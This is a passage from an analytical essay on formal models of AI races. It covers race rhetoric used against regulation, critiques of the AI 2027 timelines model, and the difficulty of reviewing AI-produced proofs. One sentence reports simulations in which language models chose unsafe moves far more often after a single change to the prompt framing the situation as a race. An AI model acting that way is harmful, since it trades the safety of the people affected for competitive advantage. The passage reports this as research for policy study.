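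These examples show that people cite the race as a reason to remove safeguards, but they are weaker evidence that talk of a race changed anyone's behaviour. Companies that dislike regulation might oppose it anyway, and the moratorium failed despite the race argument. Real competition also produces talk of a race. *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* acknowledges that the rhetoric partly reflected real changes, because research groups were competing for a limited number of talented researchers and China had announced ambitions for global leadership.

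The American missile build-up after Khrushchev's exaggerations is better evidence, because the true size of the Soviet force cannot explain it. In Pham and colleagues' simulations, changing one sentence of the prompt also made language models choose unsafe moves far more often. People may respond much less strongly, which researchers could test by repeating the human experiment and telling half of the pairs that they are in a race and the other half that they are developing a shared technology.

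Formal models and scenarios can become part of the debate about AI races. Abiri, who argues for stronger regulation, cites the AI 2027 scenario to illustrate how racing leaves less time for arms-control diplomacy. Someone else could take a model in which everyone races as proof that a rival will race. Tan's paper carries this risk because it rules out mutual waiting by assumption. A reader who misses that assumption will think there is less hope for restraint than the payoffs imply.

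### What critics gain from a model

The best argument for formal models is that they are easier to criticise than prose. For example, titotal's tests of the AI 2027 timelines program exposed a coding error. A critic could not have found this kind of error in a paragraph that simply predicted superhuman coders by 2027.

Formalising an argument can also reveal mistakes in the sources it relies on. *The Lebrun–Salamon conjecture is true in dimension up to 56* (2026), a mathematics paper with a partial Lean formalisation, reports that an AI agent found problems with two claims from the literature while trying to extend the result. One claim was wrong as published, and the formal version of the other did not match its source.

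A critic can also work out how much a disputed premise matters. Two people who disagree about whether AI research already accelerates itself can put their own figures into Cunningham and colleagues' formula. They then disagree mainly about how fast software efficiency grows and how much AI has raised researchers' productivity, both of which researchers could measure better.

Careful prose can do some of this. Abiri divides the case for deregulation into three premises: that a technological lead lasts, that regulation slows innovation, and that the speed gained makes the country safer. Abiri disputes the first premise by noting that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine percent to two percent in 13 months.

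If the gap shrank by the same proportion each month, it shrank by about 11 percent a month, close to Gan's assumption that copying closes 10.6 percent of the gap each month. The comparison is rough, because the real gap also depends on the follower's own research and the leader's further progress. But with a formal model, a critic who thinks leads last longer can lower Gan's figure and see how the results change.

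Rerunning a model shows only the effects of premises that the modeller included. Gan's game has no input for employees who refuse to continue, so a critic can try every setting without learning how much their refusal would matter. Another problem is that AI can now produce formal work faster than people can review it. Gusev and Bernal Neira estimate that they would need months to review what their agents produced in a few weeks. They note that comparing a formal statement and its definitions with the intended claim usually takes much less work than checking the whole proof. A reviewer with little time should therefore start with a takeoff or race model's equations, payoffs and definition of capability.
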